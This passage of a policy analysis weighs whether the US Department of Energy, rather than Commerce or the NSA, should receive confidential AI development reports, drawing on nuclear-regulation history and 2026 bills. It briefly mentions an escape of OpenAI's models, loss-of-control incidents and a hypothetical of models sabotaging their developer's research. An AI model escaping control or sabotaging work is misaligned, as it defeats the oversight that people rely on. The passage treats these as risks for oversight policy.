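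Even at $1 million a year each, a dozen experts would cost $12 million, which is trivial for a department with a budget of around $50 billion. The more likely obstacle is a laboratory's reluctance to pay a 30-year-old AI researcher several times as much as a senior weapons designer.

The laboratories could gain experience without the Department building a frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists points out that researchers can learn a great deal by experimenting on models that others have trained, or by training small ones, for millions of dollars a year in computing. The Federation wants a new contractor-run AI laboratory under the Commerce Department, and says that recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up. An existing national laboratory could start sooner.

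The laboratories would need steady funding to keep good people. In 2023, as the Department's $1.8 billion project to build a new generation of supercomputers was ending, its advisers warned that uncertainty about what came next was causing anxiety and that many staff might leave for industry. AI researchers would have even more tempting offers.

Borrowing people is faster. The usual federal exchange programme, under the *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970*, lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and many nonprofits, but not from for-profit companies. Trump's June 2026 memorandum also told the Office of Personnel Management to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts whom the government could call on when needed. The office must consult the Secretary of Energy, among others, about the reserve.

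Current employees of AI developers would have the most recent knowledge but also the most serious conflicts of interest. An engineer on loan from OpenAI, for example, would learn a competitor's methods by reading Anthropic's reports. Former employees would be a better choice if they sold their shares and agreed not to return to a developer for a year or two. Academics and staff from groups like METR would have fewer conflicts but less experience training the largest models. Anyone hired would have outdated knowledge within a few years, so the Department would need to keep replacing some of the team.

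If the Department has to bring in a dozen outside experts on AI research to interpret the reports, they could do the same work at Commerce or the NSA. The Department can offer them flexible employment and colleagues who are good at statistics and computing, but it would not have the special knowledge of AI research that it has of nuclear weapons.

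## Do the weapons mission and the Department's own AI programme disqualify it?

Neither disqualifies the Department, but its AI programme is the more serious problem. The Department promotes AI in partnership with the companies that would file development reports, and it is building AI systems that could benefit from information in those reports. The weapons mission is mainly a reason to keep reports unrelated to weapons away from the weapons laboratories. Congress could reduce both problems by creating an independent office inside the Department, but no bill so far would create one.

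### Use of the reports for weapons

The most direct fear is that the Department would use companies' methods to build better weapons. It already wants AI for that purpose. When NNSA asked companies for ideas under the Genesis Mission, the Department's main AI programme, it listed "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" among its aims. Scientific American counted seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the 26 the Department first set for the programme.

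Tri-Valley CAREs' *Project Genesis at LLNL* warns that AI could speed up weapons work while public oversight stays the same or gets harder. The group, which campaigns on the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, is concerned about how the laboratory uses AI. No prominent critic seems to have made the same argument about development reports, but it applies to them fairly easily. A report would contain nothing about warheads, but if it described a better way to train AI, that method would be useful for almost any AI system, including one that helps design a warhead. Trade-secret law probably would not stop a federal researcher from using the method inside the Department.

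A law that allowed the reports to be used only for evaluating risk would be harder to enforce than a ban on leaks, because a scientist who has read about a good idea can't forget it, and nobody else can easily tell where the idea came from. The safest rule would bar people who build AI for weapons from reading the reports.

Most of the Department's laboratories do open science and NNSA is a separate organisation, as the Department's supporters can point out. By law, NNSA's staff take orders from their own administrator, and elsewhere in the Department only the Secretary can direct them, through that administrator. But the Secretary runs both NNSA and the rest of the Department, and Genesis brings the two closer together. The Department describes one Genesis team that prepares scientific data from both and another that connects their computing.

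This reply also weakens the case for choosing the Department, because the isolated networks and most of the cleared staff belong to the weapons side. If Congress sent the reports to a laboratory that does only open science, it would avoid the weapons mission but lose much of the security. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest might be a reasonable compromise, since both belong to the Office of Science and also do classified work.

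### Secrecy from the public and Congress

Tri-Valley CAREs' *Letter to the Editor, Pleasanton Weekly* complains that Livermore "already operates behind enormous secrecy" and that AI could make its decisions harder to challenge. The equivalent worry about development reports is that officials would classify a finding the public needed, such as evidence that a company could no longer follow what its own AI researchers were doing.

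S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would make this more likely because it calls for classified tests and, where feasible, classified assessments by outside experts. The Secretary would still have to send Congress a plan every year. Members of Congress can read classified material, but they can't discuss it in public, and many of their aides lack the clearance to read it.

Congress tried to solve this problem in 1946 by creating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the law entitled to be told almost everything about the nuclear programme. The committee was well informed, but it became one of the strongest promoters of nuclear power, and other members of Congress had little independent information to question it with. Congress abolished it in 1977. A law on development reports could avoid a repeat by naming several committees with different interests to receive the reports and requiring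 an unclassified summary.

### Refusal to cooperate

AI researchers have sometimes refused military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Defense Department, and Google let the contract lapse. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

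However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked with the weapons side of the Department, and many of the industry's employees signed the July letter asking for government help in pacing automated AI research. This suggests that researchers object more to particular uses of AI than to the government knowing what they are doing. A credible promise not to use the reports for weapons would therefore matter a lot.

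A company could not refuse to file reports under a law with penalties like those in S. 2938, but an unwilling company could answer every question as narrowly as possible, and its engineers could decline to explain things. METR relied partly on interviews with Anthropic's staff, and a government reader would need similar help from a company's employees.

### The view from abroad

Other governments might see a weapons agency collecting AI secrets and conclude that the United States was preparing to use AI as a weapon. This is a prediction, since none appears to have objected publicly to the four congressional proposals on these grounds. The administration's language makes that reaction more plausible. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created the programme, compares it to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". According to the Department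 of Energy, Energy Secretary Chris Wright also invoked the Manhattan Project when the programme began and promised to make America the global leader in AI.

Allies have not been deterred so far. The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes an agreement under which Japan became the first foreign partner in Genesis. But an ally joining a science programme is little evidence of how China would react to secret reports.

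Weapons laboratories have also helped rivals to trust each other. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments wanted to know whether they could verify a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, so Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan with a technique developed at Los Alamos. If countries ever agree to limit automated AI research, they will need people who know how to check compliance without giving away secrets, and some of them work at the laboratories.

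### Nationalisation

S. 2938 would have the Department develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the clause ominous and quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who describes the bill as "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI."

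Ball's phrase overstates what the bill would do at first, since a developer that complied with the bill could still release a model that failed every test. The phrase fits the next stage better, because the Secretary would have to recommend licensing rules to Congress.

Some of the bill's supporters welcome the clause, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. MIRI's post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) takes the clause as a sign that the sponsors take the danger seriously. The post doesn't object to the Department as host. It mainly complains that the bill lacks an international plan and doesn't require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally.

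The Department's history gives critics some reason to worry about nationalisation. A 1946 law made the US government the sole owner of plutonium and enriched uranium. Private companies could not own reactors until 1954, or the nuclear fuel inside them until 1964. The Department's contractor-run laboratories would also be a ready-made model for a nationalised AI company.

But sending the reports elsewhere would not remove the risk, because a president who wanted to take over an AI company could pick any department for the job. In 1952 President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that the president had no power to do it without Congress. A president trying to take over an AI company would face the same legal obstacle. Under S. 2938 the Department could only propose nationalisation, and Congress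 would have to pass another law to carry it out.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, mainly by building a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The order puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of the work inside the Department, while the president's science adviser leads it across the government. The Secretary delegated daily management to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, who also oversees the Office of Science.

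Within a month the Department had signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. The Department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with chipmakers and cloud companies. In February 2026 the Department set up a consortium for companies and laboratories to work together. The Department says the consortium's working groups cover subjects including AI model development.

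By July, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. By its first anniversary, the programme had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026).

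The pledges are worth more than a quarter of the Office of Science's annual budget, but that comparison probably exaggerates the Department's dependence on frontier developers. More than 60% of the total comes from the two chipmakers, which would not have to file development reports unless they also trained frontier models. The companies are also giving products rather than cash, and a credit with a list price of $1 million costs its provider less than $1 million.

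Most of the research is ordinary science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 projects that will share $159 million, including a simulation of a fusion machine, a database for designing hardier crops and a system for running particle accelerators.

The phrase "Super Intelligence" in that title does not show that the Department is trying to build AI that surpasses humans. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" because, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the old name no longer suited the technology. The legal definition stayed the same, as *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes. The order also applies to the Commerce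 Department and every other agency that might receive the reports.

The new name could still cause confusion. S. 2938 defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, work by itself for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. If the bill passed, the Department would be advertising "Super Intelligence" for geothermal energy while advising Congress on how to prevent superintelligence. The order also shows how close the government is to the industry. Stanciuc reports that six technology leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed the same page as Trump.

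### The Department's conflicting roles

The Department promotes AI, so it has a reason to play down bad news. Under the Genesis order, the Secretary must report to the president every year on the programme's scientific results and its partnerships with companies. If an analyst concluded from a development report that Anthropic's research had become too automated for people to supervise, the warning might have to pass through officials whose success depended on getting more scientists to use Anthropic's models.

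Those officials are already under pressure to show that Genesis is worth its cost. In November 2026 Gil disputed reports that the Department was diverting other research money to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But Gil has also told Axios that the government should be "much more proactive" about AI and should act before a crisis. An official with that view might value an early warning more than most.

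The Department is also a customer. Scientists at Los Alamos came to depend on OpenAI's models within months, so their work could suffer if a dispute over a report led OpenAI to withdraw its support. A company, in turn, might feel obliged to donate computing to an agency that could fine it, or might donate in the hope of gentler questions.

As a partner, the Department puts its scientists and company staff on the same projects. Wilkinson notes that teams applying for the largest Genesis grants had to include a company. A laboratory scientist could therefore read Anthropic's report and then work with OpenAI's engineers. Even without intending to reveal a secret, the scientist could steer the project away from an approach that Anthropic had found useless. The Genesis order requires rules to protect trade secrets in work done under the programme, but these would not automatically cover reports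 filed under another law.

Finally, the Department could become a rival to AI companies. The Genesis order directs it to train scientific foundation models (large models that scientists can adapt to many tasks) and to create AI agents that automate research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell AI to scientists. A company's account of how its agents plan experiments and learn from failed ones would be very useful to a Department team building agents for a chemistry laboratory, even though the Department is not competing to build the best general-purpose model.

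Poneman (2024), a former deputy secretary of energy, argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that Idaho National Laboratory can help competing reactor companies at the same time by signing strict confidentiality agreements and giving each company a separate team. This approach could keep Anthropic's secrets from OpenAI. It would do less to keep them from the Department, which has its own AI programme, whereas the Idaho laboratory doesn't sell reactors in competition with the companies it helps.

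### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar conflict, and Congress eventually broke up the agency. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* made the Commission responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear power industry and protecting the public from accidents. For years the Commission put most of its money and attention into encouraging the industry.

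The damage is clearest in how the Commission handled estimates of deaths from a reactor accident. In 1957 it published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that the worst plausible accident could kill about 3,400 people. In 1964 it asked Brookhaven to update the figures for the much larger reactors that companies were planning. The new estimates ran as high as 45,000 deaths. The Commission did not release the papers until 1973, after critics threatened to sue.

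The Commission also struggled to listen to its own experts. In the early 1970s, small tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheated reactor core. The Commission issued safety rules anyway. At hearings that began in 1972 and lasted more than a year, engineers from its laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate.

By then the Commission had already tried to separate regulation from reactor development internally. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, so that they no longer answered to the manager in charge of developing reactors. But the same commissioners still oversaw both, and critics continued to distrust their decisions.

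The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspecting civilian reactors, with no duty to promote them. Research and weapons went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The split helped but did not solve every problem. In January 1979 the new regulator withdrew its support for the summary of a reactor safety study begun under the old Commission, after reviewers found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. A body responsible for promoting nuclear power would have found that harder. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the new regulator for concentrating on licensing and sometimes favouring the industry's convenience over safety.

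The split also left out the weapons factories, where the Department continued to supervise itself. In June 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads, to investigate environmental crimes. The Department had owned the plant and overseen its contractor throughout. The contractor pleaded guilty in 1992.

The comparison with AI has limits. The Atomic Energy Commission decided whether companies could build and run reactors. An agency that only received reports on AI development would have no such power, so it couldn't approve a dangerous model to please a partner. The Commission also promoted the same reactors it licensed, whereas Genesis promotes AI for science, and most of its projects have little to do with how OpenAI or Anthropic automates its own research.

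But the Commission did not need its licensing power to withhold the Brookhaven figures, which were bad news about a technology it was promoting. An agency that receives development reports could do the same. S. 2938 would make the comparison closer, because the Department would test models, choose what to ask each company and recommend the licensing rules.

### The Energy Information Administration

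The Department already has an office that collects companies' secrets without much interference from the officials who promote energy. Congress created this office, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), in 1977, after the 1973 oil crisis showed how much the government relied on the industry for basic figures about oil. Refineries, pipelines, power companies and others must answer its surveys, and those that refuse can be fined more than $10,000 a day.

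EIA's independence rests on a short passage of law. Its administrator, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, doesn't need permission from anyone else in the Department to collect or analyse information, and can publish statistical and forecasting reports without any other federal official approving their substance. In December 2018, while the Trump administration was trying to revive the coal industry, EIA published a forecast that Americans would use less coal that year than in any year since 1979.

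EIA's confidentiality rules are more complicated because it collects data under two systems. Under the older one, EIA withholds a company's trade secrets from the public but must give them to other parts of the Department that need them for their work, and to other federal agencies, including regulators, that request them for official use. In 1991 the Justice Department concluded that EIA had to give confidential company data to antitrust investigators.

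The newer system comes from the *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002*. When EIA promises confidentiality under this law, as it does for its weekly survey of natural gas in storage, it can use the answers only for statistics. Nobody may use them to regulate, prosecute or otherwise affect the company that gave them. An employee who deliberately reveals the data can go to prison for up to five years. The penalty also covers contractors who have agreed to follow the law, so it closes the gap that the *Trade Secrets Act* would leave at the national laboratories.

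### A similar wall for development reports

Both of EIA's systems would need changes to suit development reports. The older one would let the officials who run Genesis ask for the reports, while the newer one would prevent the officials who received them from acting on what they learned. For example, if one company's models had begun to sabotage its research, the office could publish a statistic about sabotage across the industry but could not tell the White House which company had the problem.

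Industry-wide totals would also protect companies' data less well in AI than in the energy business, which has thousands of firms. Suppose five developers report how many AI agents they use for research, and the published total is 100,000. A company with 60,000 would know that its four competitors had 40,000 between them. If it already had good estimates for three, it could estimate the fourth.

Congress could write a third set of rules, under which an independent office would receive the reports. The law would bar the staff of Genesis and the weapons programme from seeing them, though an exception could let NNSA see any passage about nuclear weapons. The office could use a report only to assess risks from AI. It could name a company in a warning to a short list of officials and congressional committees without first asking the Secretary. Anyone who leaked or misused the information would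 face the penalties in the 2002 law.

The wall would make it harder to staff the office with experts. EIA mostly collects standard figures, such as barrels of oil in a tank, which a statistician can check without having run a refinery. Reviewing a development report requires an understanding of AI research, and many of the laboratories' best candidates probably work on Genesis. They would have to leave those projects and stay away from them for a year or two afterwards. An office of about a dozen analysts should be able to manage this, but the Department would lose one of its few hiring advantages, the chance for staff to move freely between oversight and research.

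Legal independence also doesn't guarantee enough money or staff. EIA lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees in 2025 and cancelled that year's international energy forecast. The president can also dismiss its administrator. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, another statistical agency, hours after it published weak employment figures. A fixed term for the head of the new office might help, although the courts could strike down limits on the president's power to remove officials. A duty to send its findings to Congress and the White House at the same time would be harder to evade, because Congress would already have the findings if the president then fired the head.

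## Why have most bills and orders chosen other agencies?

Most bills name the Commerce Department because it already housed the government's main team for testing frontier AI and had close links with the industry. The White House has relied more on the National Security Agency (NSA) because its main order on frontier models concerns hacking. But the Commerce team, CAISI, lost leaders, influence and independence in 2026, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy.

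### The Romney group's choice

Senator Romney's group listed the Department of Energy as a possible overseer in April 2024, but it had chosen the Department of Commerce by the time it introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act that December. The sponsors did not explain why. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Hassan's office, Senator Moran mentions feedback from technology companies and government, and Senator Reed says he hopes an office at Commerce will support innovation.

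One reason may be that a new office at the Department of Energy would have had to compete with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, or depend on it. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and in October President Biden made it the government's main contact for AI companies. The senators' bill told the new Commerce office to work with the institute.

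The Department kept a supporting role. The text that the U.S. Congress published requires the office to coordinate with eight named agencies, with the Department and NNSA listed separately. Each agency would have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. This requirement would have brought in fewer weapons experts than it seems, because it covers an agency's own employees and most of the Department's scientists work for contractors.

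The bill would have given Commerce little information about automated AI research. It covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", which seems to leave out a model that only its developer's staff can use. It lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills from the summer of 2026 cover internal models, and both would send the information to the Commerce Department. The broader one, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would have the Commerce Secretary appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules and receive the reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*.

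Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights and loss of control. According to IFP, they would have 72 hours to report an incident and would have to state whether it involved internal use. This requirement would probably have covered the escape of OpenAI's models in July. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, does not include such a requirement.

Large developers would also have to send Commerce periodic confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years. No other bill comes as close to requiring regular reports on development, but these would contain much less than METR saw at Anthropic. Each developer would submit a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a material risk of a model contributing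 to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If AI doubled the speed of a company's research, the company could decide that this created no such risk, and the Under Secretary might never see the figures behind that decision.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed private auditor and give it unredacted records whenever it asked. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 90 days, and renew the order after a new finding.

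This arrangement would reduce the need for a secure government archive, since the most valuable details would stay with the company and its auditor. But the government would depend on an auditor that the company chose and paid. Apparently to address this, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the auditors were independent.

The bill also uses the same compute threshold as S. 2938, 10^26 operations. According to the summary, the Under Secretary could raise that threshold, but there is no mention of lowering it as training becomes more efficient.

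### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the other bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) (H.R. 9477), in June. It has no compute threshold. The Commerce Secretary would decide which models and developers to cover, giving particular weight to what the models can do.

A covered developer would have seven days to report certain events. One is evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to believe the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious. IFP reads the bill as covering models a company uses only internally.

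The word "unprompted" could exclude most of what a government would want to know. OpenAI's agents mainly do tasks that researchers give them, so a lawyer could argue that a researcher had prompted all of that work, even if the agent then ran alone for a day. Without the word, Commerce would have to define how much acceleration is "material", because every leading model speeds up AI research to some extent. The report would also describe an ability only at the time the developer noticed it, so it would not show whether the company's research was twice as fast a year later.

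The bill protects the reports fairly well. It exempts them from public requests by citing FOIA's third exemption. Governments could not use a report to regulate or punish the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still act to prevent harm. Commerce could share reports with other agencies under the same limits, so the Department could receive the ones it needed. But the bill adds no criminal penalty for leaks, so the gap in the *Trade Secrets Act* would remain if the Department passed a report to a contractor at Livermore.

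The Commerce Secretary would also have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the reports, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent. The ten include the chair of the Senate committee that oversees the Department of Energy.

Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Executive Order 14409

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, the White House told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for assessing how well AI models can hack. They had to consult Commerce through NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The order doesn't name the Department of Energy, though it allows coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate".

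The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The subject, cybersecurity, explains most of these choices. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and defends American ones, CISA protects civilian networks, and the Treasury handles the security of the financial system. The Department's absence is still a little surprising, because it has a cybersecurity office for the electricity grid and other energy systems.

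Personal influence may have mattered too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a struggle within the administration over the export controls that Commerce placed on Anthropic's models later that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were among the people the president listened to. The article does not mention Energy Secretary Chris Wright.

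The order is weak evidence about who should hold development reports because it concerns one dangerous ability, hacking. A model's score on a hacking test provides little information about how the company built the model.

### The cryptography findings

A better guide is how developers acted when they had a real secret to tell the government. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding the methods they used.

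*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies went to the NSA and CAISI, as did Google to a lesser extent. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to newer encryption faster.

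Three days later Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke for the administration. Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the "Super Intelligence Force", a White House group on AI that Trump announced in October (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

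The Department of Energy did not sign the 2 December statement, and VandeHei describes no role for it, though its laboratories may have advised in private. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them. This overstates the case, since NNSA has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and CAISSI tests models regularly. But few people outside the NSA could judge how serious a new attack on encryption was, so a finding of that kind would go there, and a finding about warheads would go to NNSA for the same reason. Neither agency is an obvious choice for evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

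VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. He writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". The NSA has pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). If VandeHei is right, the government already learns some of what development reports would contain, but outsiders can't tell what it asks for or whether anybody checks its decisions.

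The NSA has a conflict of interest of its own. It should help Americans fix weaknesses in encryption, but it could also use them to read foreign messages. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, and reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had probably stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before an unknown group published the tool. Many computers still lacked the fix that May, when other hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The Department's weapons work is therefore a weak reason to consider the NSA a safer choice.

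The NSA's expertise did not guarantee a clear warning either. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that seemingly mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how bad the problem was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply before the coordinated statements of 5 December.

### The case for Commerce

Commerce's clearest advantage is that AI companies already work with it. After its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it made similar ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, so all five companies' lawyers have already negotiated with Commerce over what its staff may see. This advantage was greater in 2024, before the Department of Energy signed its own memorandums with the same companies for the Genesis Mission.

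IFP also points to expertise elsewhere in Commerce. One office has what IFP considers the government's best knowledge of semiconductors, another handles export controls on AI, and a third employs analysts who follow the AI industry. This expertise would help with the compute section of a development report. If a company claimed to have used half its computing power on experiments, a chip specialist could check whether the company's stated total was plausible given the chips it had bought. The Department of Energy's supercomputer engineers could do much of this, but they would know less about the chip market.

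IFP's plan would make CAISSI the government's hub for AI expertise. Commerce would lead on frontier AI and work with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy. IFP gives specific jobs to the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but not to the Department of Energy. It would also station CAISSI staff inside the companies, where they could learn about major research projects directly. They might learn more there than from a written report, because they could ask why an experiment failed.

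Export controls could also make companies less open with Commerce. After Commerce used them against Anthropic in June, a company might hesitate to tell the department, in confidence, that its next model was far more capable. But a warning is more useful to an agency that can act on it, as Commerce can with export controls.

Committee politics probably favours Commerce too. The Senate sent both the Romney group's bill and S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, even though S. 2938 would put the programme in the Department of Energy. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST but not the Department or NNSA, and senators rarely want to give a new programme to an agency that their own committee doesn't supervise. Jurisdiction favoured the Department in 2024, when Joe Manchin, then chair of the Energy Committee, proposed a large AI programme there. It matters less in the House, because the Science Committee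 covers both NIST and the Department's civilian laboratories. Jurisdiction helps to explain where the bills put the work, but it is no reason to think Commerce would do it better.

### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI is small for the job these bills would give its department. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. The British AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. IFP wants CAISSI to have at least $84 million a year and has previously recommended a staff of 184.

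The centre has some excellent people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on keeping models aligned with human intentions. But it has had trouble getting people to listen. According to Transformer, CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's withdrawn models days before they went offline, but its findings had little influence on the decision to withdraw them.

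In April the White House also removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISSI, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May Commerce took down the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models.

By autumn the centre was becoming less separate from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISSI.

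In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) relies on two unnamed former officials. By then Burns's replacement had also resigned, and the head of NIST was the centre's acting head.

Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. The second view is reasonable, since officials had been ignoring the centre. But Kratsios also leads the Genesis Mission across the government, so CAISSI's staff may now answer to an official whose success depends partly on the companies they test. Critics of the Department worry about the same conflict of interest there.

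Given this, a company deciding what to tell CAISI might trust the centre's scientists but still wonder who in the White House would read their notes.

### Would the Department be better protected?

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, the Defense Department or the State Department, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. The members worried that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy appealed to them because of its national security resources and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Transformer does not expect a move soon.

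Moving CAISSI to the Department wouldn't remove the conflict they describe, because the Department promotes AI through Genesis. The Department does have some advantages in resisting political interference. The White House can easily neglect a centre with $15 million, but the weapons laboratories are far larger and have senators who fight for their budgets. Most of the laboratories' scientists work for contractors, so the president can't dismiss them directly.

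But a dozen analysts of AI research would have little of that protection. If they angered the White House, the laboratory's director might give them up to protect the rest of the budget. Contractors can also dismiss people whose views cause trouble. In 2014 Los Alamos laid off James Doyle, a political scientist, the year after he published an article in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons. The laboratory had cleared the article but later decided it contained classified information.

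Security clearances give officials another way to remove an unwelcome expert. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department did not void that decision until 2022. An analyst who read AI development reports on a classified network could similarly lose access to them and therefore lose the job.

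The Department's federal staff are also vulnerable to layoffs. In February 2025, during government-wide staff cuts, it dismissed more than 300 NNSA employees according to news reports, or fewer than 50 according to the Department, then tried to bring most of them back within days. Helping to look after nuclear warheads did not protect these employees, so the staff of a small AI office would probably not be safe either.

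The Department's duty to test AI models for nuclear risks and CAISSI's freedom to publish both ended in June 2026. A statute would be harder to undo. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered that month, would write CAISSI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Congress could also protect an office at the Department by statute, but it would have to create the office first, while CAISSI already has staff who know the companies.

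## Could the Department hold part of the information without being the main recipient?

The Commerce Department could receive development reports, while the Department of Energy holds only what its laboratories are unusually good at judging or storing. That would mainly be evidence that a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and perhaps a few training methods valuable enough to need highly secure storage. But somebody would have to decide where each piece of information goes, and a person who sees only one piece may misjudge how serious it is.

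There are four main ways to do it. The Department could receive only nuclear findings. Commerce could receive everything and refer difficult questions to cleared laboratory staff. A national laboratory could store the most sensitive annexes for others to read on site. Or Commerce could set up its own contractor-run laboratory.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a Commerce laboratory. The ATOMIC Act comes close to the nuclear-only arrangement, since it would have NNSA test models' nuclear knowledge. The referral system and the reading room are hypothetical, although existing bills contain parts of both.

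### Nuclear findings only

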